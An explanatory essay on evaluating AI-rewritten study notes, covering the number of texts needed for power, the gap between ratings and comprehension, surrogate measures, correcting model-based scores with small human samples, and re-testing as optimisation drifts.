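Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, use an imaginary brain-imaging experiment to explain the problem. Suppose part of the brain responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would report a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. That conclusion requires an analysis that treats the words as a sample from all nouns and verbs, just as it treats the participants as a sample of people. In their simulations with moderate differences between items, the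 usual analysis overstated the evidence most when there were many participants and few items. The correct analysis cut the standardised effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 items, and by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items.

The same applies to notes. Suppose the program's rewrites improve students' results by an average of 6 points, but the gain varies from note to note with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer tests *m* notes with *N* students, the standard error of the average gain is about

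√(8²/*m* + *s*²/*N*),

where *s* covers everything that varies between students. Recruiting more students shrinks only the second term. The table shows what remains with an unlimited number of students.

| Notes tested | Standard error (points) | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 32% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 56% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 85% |
| 32 | 1.4 | 99% |

With four notes, the trial would miss a real average gain of 6 points about two times in three, even if every student in the country took part. The figures for four and eight notes also somewhat overstate the trial's ability to detect a gain, because the developer would have to estimate the variation between notes from very few notes.

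She can spread the same students over more notes, so the extra work is mainly writing questions for each topic. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly recommends that anyone repeating such a trial use new texts as well as new people, and often more texts than before.

*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* describes a randomised trial in which people understood an AI-simplified report better than the radiologist's original. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports that both the general public and healthcare students understood a rewritten hospital letter better and were more satisfied with it. These results are encouraging for AI rewriting, but the first trial tested only one kind of report and the second only one letter.

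### Giving models and people the same versions

If students do better with the rewritten note, the developer knows that it helps, but not how well the models' scores predicted the improvement. To find out, she has to test both versions on models and students, asking them the same questions and letting them see the note as they answer. Suppose the results are as follows (the student figures are invented, like A's).

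| Reader | Teacher's note | Rewritten note | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56% | 62% | +6 |
| Students | 60% | 61% | +1 |

A's gain is 5 points larger than the students', but both gains are uncertain. With 283 students per group, the students' gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If A got 16 questions right only with the rewritten note and 10 right only with the teacher's, its gain has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 5²), or about 5.5, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 16 points, and the developer couldn't tell which gain is larger.

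Most of the uncertainty here comes from the model, and it is easy to run the model on more questions. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error of A's gain falls to 1.6 points and the interval narrows to roughly 0 to 10. Most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the students.

A single pair of notes gives only one such difference. With 20 or 30 pairs, she could also see whether the notes that help A most help students most, and use the pattern to correct A's scores for other notes.

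### A trial that followed most of these steps

Guidroz and colleagues' trial is a good model for the developer because it tested texts simplified with a prompt that had already been revised hundreds of times, guided by automated checks. The researchers chose 31 excerpts in six subject areas and wrote two five-option questions about each, without looking at the simplified versions. They screened out people who had studied the subject and randomly assigned the rest to one of six groups. Each group read the original, the simplified text or both, and answered with or without the text in view.

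The overall gain with the text in view, 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3), hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Texts | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 5 | 14.6 |
| Finance | 7 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 3.8 |
| Law | 5 | 3.5 |

The paper doesn't give exact figures for the other two subjects, biology and literature or philosophy. Each subject had about 800 participants, so an overall gain of only 3.9 points means that accuracy in these two fell by about 2 points on average, which could easily be chance.

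The researchers measured perceived effort by asking participants after each text how easy it had been to answer the questions, on a five-point scale. The average ease rating rose by 0.33 points with the simplified texts, and confidence in the answers rose by 0.24. Confidence increased significantly in both biology and literature, where accuracy apparently didn't improve.

The large gain on biomedical papers was measured on ten questions. Three of them, with rises of 38, 28 and 28 points, seem to account for more than half of the gain. In all three, the correct option is worded much more like the simplified text than like the original. One question is about what happens to the lungs in a certain disease, and the correct answer mentions scarring. The simplified text uses "scarring", while the original has only "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". Readers may have understood more because the simplified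 text explained the term, or they may have just matched the word "scarring" in the text to the answer. Questions that require readers to apply what they have read would help to distinguish these explanations.

The trial had no comparison text of equal length, and simplified versions could be longer than the originals because they explained terms. The simplified text about the lung disease, for example, has about 115 words, and the original has about 90. The trial also had no expert's version, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better than Gemini.

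The analysis treats the participants as a sample and the texts as fixed, so the interval of 1.6 to 6.3 points describes what to expect if other people read the same 31 excerpts. An interval that also covered new excerpts would be wider, probably much wider given the differences between subject areas. Guidroz and colleagues added people rather than texts because choosing excerpts and writing questions took manual work.

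### Studies that stop at ratings

He-Yueya and colleagues optimised algebra worksheets against a model's predictions, but asked teachers rather than pupils to judge the result. They first tried using models to simulate pupils. GPT-4, playing a complete beginner, solved about 40% of the test problems after reading six sentences of a lesson, so they used GPT-3.5 to predict pupils' scores instead. Its predictions reproduced two known findings about real students, one of which is that worked examples help beginners more than unaided practice does. That is some evidence for the method, although the original research may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

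The teachers sometimes couldn't tell apart worksheets that GPT-3.5 had scored between 60 and 90. The correlation between their preferences and the predictions is also very uncertain, because it comes from only ten worksheets. Its 95% confidence interval, by the standard approximation, runs from about 0.05 to 0.91, and more teachers would barely narrow it. To find out whether the optimisation had worked, the researchers would have had to give pupils the initial and final worksheets and then a test. The test would have needed different problems from the six behind the predictions, because the search had used those six to score every worksheet.

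Ratings can't replace such a test, because people partly rate how smoothly a text reads. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites psychological research in which people judged easier-to-process text as more credible and better, regardless of its content. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives gave AI simplifications an average of 17.3 out of 20 and human ones 15.0, while a geriatrician rated the two about equally.

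Guo and colleagues measured both ratings and comprehension. They took 50 medical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, using different instructions. The 150 participants, none with medical training, rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones. But they answered multiple-choice questions significantly more accurately after reading the human summaries. In a second test, they wrote down what they remembered, and the results did not differ significantly. A developer who relied only on ratings would have concluded that GPT-4's summaries were just as good.

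When a participant rated a summary one standard deviation higher, comprehension accuracy was about 4 to 5 percentage points higher on average. Guo and colleagues also tested ten automated measures, and only one, QAEval, significantly predicted people's accuracy. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. It therefore measures a reader model's success, and it predicted comprehension about as well as people's own ratings did. The relationship was weak, but it supports using reader models to screen texts, at least when nobody has optimised the texts against the score.

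### What a pilot can show

Few developers can start with 566 students. Suppose this one starts with 20 in each group, and each student answers ten questions. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so a true gain of 6 points has only an 11% chance of reaching significance. The observed gain would have to be about 16 points to be significant, more than two and a half times the true gain. A significant result from a pilot this small would therefore almost certainly overstate the gain, and a non-significant result would give almost no evidence about whether the note works. The developer also shouldn't use the gain observed in the pilot to choose the size of the main trial.

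A pilot is much more useful for finding faults in the test. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which four readers read 20 paragraphs, each in one of two versions, and answered two comprehension questions per paragraph. They got every question right, so the questions couldn't have revealed a difference between the versions. If a pilot of the study note had produced this result, the developer would have needed harder questions before recruiting hundreds of students. The test of the hospital letter had a milder form of the same problem, because both versions stated the date of the follow-up appointment clearly and readers did equally well with either.

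Guidroz and colleagues ran three pilots. When the texts were long and stayed in view, participants may have been searching for answers rather than trying to understand, so the researchers shortened the excerpts. Written answers were often too brief to assess, so they switched to multiple choice. Some people seemed to rely on what they already knew, so the main trial excluded anyone who had studied the subject. The pilot results also guided the simplifier's development, so people's answers had influenced it before the main trial began.

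The developer could learn similar things from ten students in an afternoon. She would see whether they finish the note, which sentences they misread and whether two of the questions have the same answer. If several come away believing there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in the interval they just calculated, she should correct the note before testing it on anyone else.

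## Correcting model scores with a small human sample

Suppose the developer's program has now rewritten 1,000 teachers' notes, each on a different topic. Model A can answer questions with all of them overnight, but testing one note on hundreds of students is a lot of work, so she can test only about 40 that way. She wants to know how far A's scores can stand in for student results on the rest.

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because the outcome they care about can take years to appear. In one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to have either died or had a recurrence (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can therefore finish much sooner. A cheap or quick measure that replaces the outcome of interest is called a *surrogate measure*,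 and Model A's gain is a surrogate for the students' gain.

### How a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the patient

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, a kind of irregular rhythm associated with a higher risk of death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial called CAST, which gave 1,498 of these patients either one of the drugs or a placebo. The researchers stopped it after following patients for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with the placebo.

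*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses a case of this kind to explain the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate generally do better, yet the treatment makes patients worse off. VanderWeele points out in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013) that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated. In the study notes example, the treatment is rewriting a note. Students may generally do well with the notes that A does well with, but rewriting a note in dense shorthand could still raise A's score and lower the students' scores.

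*Informed decision‐making* sets out a strict criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. It requires a test for an effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. To guarantee this, Prentice required that the surrogate capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the outcome any better.

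For texts, this means that any two notes on a topic that give A the same score must also help students equally. A passage about something A already knows breaks this rule because it can help students without changing A's score. A cue that only models respond to also breaks it. Few surrogates in medicine meet the standard either, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. A more practical test is how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome.

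### High scores and large gains

A surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help them. The same can happen with notes, as in this invented example. The scores are the percentages of correct answers, first with the teacher's note and then with the rewritten one.

| Topic | Model A | Students | A's gain | Students' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 82 → 86 | 80 → 82 | +4 | +2 |
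| Confidence intervals | 56 → 62 | 60 → 61 | +6 | +1 |
| Regression | 40 → 50 | 48 → 45 | +10 | −3 |

Over the six notes, A's scores and the students' scores have a correlation of 0.97, because averages are easy and regression is hard for both. But their gains move in opposite directions, and the rewrite that helped A most is the one that hurt students. The developer therefore has to check whether notes with larger model gains also have larger human gains, which a high correlation between scores doesn't show.

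Buyse and colleagues discuss breast cancer patients who took drugs before surgery. Those with no remaining tumour at surgery had less than half the risk of a recurrence or a similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on such events. The corresponding figure for the quicker measure mentioned above, recurrence or death, was 85%. Both figures are uncertain because they come from 12 and 8 trials, respectively.

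One reason for such a gap is that patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment, much as everyone does well on averages. A treatment can also affect survival through a mechanism the surrogate doesn't capture. Similarly, a rewrite's length can put students off but has no effect on A.

To check gains directly, the developer can plot one point per note, with A's gain on one axis and the students' on the other, and fit a line:

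human gain = λ₀ + λ₁ × model gain + scatter.

*Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* explains how medical researchers use the same equation, with one point per trial. For a perfect surrogate, λ₀ is zero, λ₁ is nonzero, and there is no scatter. The developer also needs λ₁ to be positive, but in the table it is about −0.9, so choosing the notes with the largest model gains would select the worst ones for students.

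### Correcting the average

Even if A's gains are much larger than the students', a small human sample can correct their average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few real measurements. If M is the model's gain from a note and H is the students', the estimate of the students' average gain is

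average M over all notes − average (M − H) over the notes tested on both.

Suppose A gains an average of 12 points over the 1,000 notes. On the 40 notes that students also tested, A gains 11 points and the students gain 4. A therefore overstates the students' gain by 7 points, so the corrected estimate of their average gain over all 1,000 notes is 12 − 7 = 5 points.

The students' own average was 4. The estimate is higher because A gained slightly less from these 40 notes than from the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to include weaker notes. (The published formula keeps the two sets of notes separate. Averaging A's gain over the other 960 notes would give 5.04.)

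The method doesn't assume that A predicts people well. If A predicts them poorly, the differences M − H vary a lot and the margin of error is wide. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently and found that its confidence intervals were valid, while those of an earlier correction method were valid only under very strong assumptions.

The correction assumes that the 40 notes are a random sample of the 1,000. If the developer gave students the notes she thought were best, the 7 points would apply only to notes like those. The model's scores and the students' scores also need to come from the same kind of test and use the same comparison, which here is the teacher's note.

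The correction subtracts the same 7 points from every note, so it leaves A's ranking of them unchanged. She can use it to tell whether the program's notes help students on average, but she still needs the plot of gains to know whether the top-ranked notes help them most.

She might instead want to know how many of the notes help students. Suppose 30% do, and A gains from 90% of those but also from 40% of the others. A gains from 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% of the notes, which overstates the 30% that help students. Testing more notes on A would not reduce this kind of bias, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses. She can estimate the 90% and the 40% from the notes tested on both A and students, then use them to estimate the share that help students as (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30.

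### How much human testing the scores save

Subtracting the full difference can make the estimate less precise than the students' results alone. If A's gains are mostly unrelated to the students', the subtraction adds A's noise to theirs. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) therefore add a weight, w:

average H + w × (average M over all notes − average M over the tested notes).

Setting w = 1 gives the formula above, and setting w = 0 ignores the model. When model scores are abundant, the best weight is the covariance of H and M divided by the variance of M. This weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ² compared with w = 0, where ρ is the correlation between the model's gains and the students'. The reduction is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 64% for 0.8. With 40 of 1,000 notes tested on students, the reductions are 8.6% and 61%.

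The table assumes that both kinds of gain have a standard deviation of 10 points from note to note and that the model can score an unlimited number of notes. The last column shows how many notes students would have to test to match the precision of testing 40 notes without a model.

| Correlation of gains | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
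| 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 15 |

Under these assumptions, the full correction is worse than using no model when the correlation is below 0.5. With the best weight, the estimate in the example would be 4.3 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 4.8 at 0.8.

Most published savings are modest. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used models' preferences to reduce the number of human comparisons needed to tell which of two chatbots people prefer. They saved up to 12.2% of the human work with existing evaluators and up to 24.8% after fine-tuning an evaluator on people's earlier choices, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.5. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, a reader model's success correlated at roughly 0.55 with an explanation's usefulness to people, which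 would save about 30% of the human work.

Noise in the human results also limits how much an automatic measure can reduce the number of human judgments needed. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found that older automatic measures of summaries and answers reduced it by only 7% to 13%. Even a perfect measure would have reduced it only to about a third of the original number, because people's judgments of the same text varied. When the researchers had people correct a summary instead of rating it, and counted the corrections, this variation fell to a third of its previous level.

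The gains measured with the developer's students are noisy too. Suppose the true human gains have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each note's measured gain has a standard error of 6 because only a limited number of students read it. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and a model that predicted the true gains perfectly would correlate at only 0.8 with the measured ones. Under the assumptions used earlier for planning a trial, getting a standard error of 6 takes about 37 students per version of a note. Forty notes would need 370 students if each read eight notes on different topics.

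### Choosing reader models by human results

Once 40 notes have human results, the developer can run any other model on the same notes and measure how strongly its gains correlate with the students'. She should look for a high correlation, even if the model's gains are larger or smaller than the students'. A model that always gains 7 points more than students would be ideal, because the correction removes the 7 points.

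Adding a second model helps only if it supplies information that A lacks. If each of *k* models has a correlation ρ with the students and the models have a correlation *r* with one another, the best combination of them reduces the variance by

*k*ρ² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a model's scores correlate with human ratings at ρ = 0.5, using them reduces the number of human ratings needed by 25%. Adding a second, equally accurate model raises the saving to 33% if the two models' scores correlate at *r* = 0.5, but only to 26% at *r* = 0.9. Even ten models save only 27% at *r* = 0.9. Similarity limits the gain here for the same reason that ten similar readers were worth fewer than two independent ones.

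With a larger panel, the developer also has to estimate more weights from the same 40 notes. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats human labels as a limited supply that every added model draws on, and reports that simple ways of combining models captured most of the useful signal on current benchmarks. A plain average of two or three dissimilar models is probably better than a carefully weighted panel of ten.

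General ability is a poor guide to which models to include. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compares models' ratings of how faithful summaries are to their source with people's ratings. On one collection, Gemma 3, a small open model, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people, as high as any single model tested. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had 0.28 on that collection and 0.02 on another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 ranks higher depends on the quality being rated. These comparisons concern ratings, so they don't show which models' task gains predict people's gains, but they give the developer even less reason to expect one model to be best for every subject.

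With 40 notes, she can easily pick a model whose gains match the students' only by chance. If she tried 20 models whose gains were unrelated to the students' and to one another, the best would still show a correlation of about 0.3 with the students' gains. She should choose the model using some of the notes and check it on the others, or on the next batch that students test.

Other recent work corrects individual scores instead of averages. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted corrections to between 20 and 320 human-annotated items, and the corrected judgments were consistently better than the raw ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) proposes matching ranks, so that the model's median score becomes the median human score. Rank matching would give the developer's model scores a realistic average and spread even if A's gains had no relation to the students', so she would still have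 to check the correlation between them.

### Why the correction expires

The 7-point correction was measured on the program's notes that students tested. If the program then continues optimising against A, it will keep any change that raises A's score, including changes that don't help students, so the gap between A's scores and the students' scores will probably grow.

In an early example that Chaganty and colleagues cite, competitors in a summarisation contest tuned their systems to score well on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The systems' scores eventually matched those of human-written summaries, but people's ratings of the systems hardly improved.

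A surrogate can also become less predictive without anyone optimising against it. In an earlier analysis of advanced bowel cancer trials, treatments' effects on how long patients went before their disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in the treatments' effects on survival. Buyse and colleagues report that the figure was 46% in a later analysis of more trials. They suggest this may be because more effective treatments had become available to patients whose disease had worsened.

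The invented figures below show what could happen to the notes. In each round, the program rewrites all 1,000 notes. The developer gives students a new random sample of 40 notes in round 1 and 20 in each later round.

| Round | A's gain, all notes | A's gain, tested notes | Students' gain, tested notes | Estimate with round 1's correction | Estimate with the round's own correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
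| 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 7 |

The students' gain has risen by about 2 points, while A's has risen by 11. If she used the old correction, she would think that the students' gain had more than tripled.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) includes this kind of check in a method for comparing versions of a chatbot. Landesberg and Narayan use a small sample of answers from one version to fit a curve that converts a model judge's scores into trusted scores. For every other version, they obtain a few new trusted scores and test whether the converted scores are right on average. If they aren't, the user has to fit a new curve or make no claim about how good that version is.

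A test of the method used 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena and five versions. With trusted scores for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly. Confidence intervals calculated from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. The curve remained accurate for three other versions, including one with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful version, however, the trusted scores averaged 0.31 lower than the curve predicted.

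However, the trusted scores in this test came from GPT-5, not from people. The experiment shows that a small sample can reveal when a conversion has stopped working. But if the judge and GPT-5 both gave higher scores for some feature that doesn't help people, the check would not have detected it.

### Testing people in every round

The developer should plan her human tests around the rounds of optimisation instead of spending the whole budget at the start:

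1. After each round, she draws notes at random from the new versions and gives them to students who haven't seen those topics.
2. She corrects that round's average with that round's results, using the weighted formula.
3. She continues the search only while the corrected human gain is still rising, whatever A's gain does.
4. She keeps the students' questions out of the program's reach.

A small sample can miss a large change in the correction, so finding no significant change is a weak reason to keep the old one. If the differences between A and the students have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 20 new notes with the original 40 gives a standard error of 2.7 points. The change from 7 to 12 points in round 2 would then not be statistically significant, though it makes the old estimate almost twice the new one. A change would have to be at least about 8 points to have an 80% chance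 of being detected.

She may care most about the notes that A ranks highest, since she is most likely to publish those. She can test a larger share of them if she weights the results when she averages them. If she tests 10 of the top 20 notes and 49 of the other 980, each of the 10 counts as 2 notes and each of the 49 as 20. She should also check the top notes separately, because their scores probably depend the most on luck and quirks. If students gain much less from them than the average correction predicts, she should stop using A's score to decide which notes to publish.
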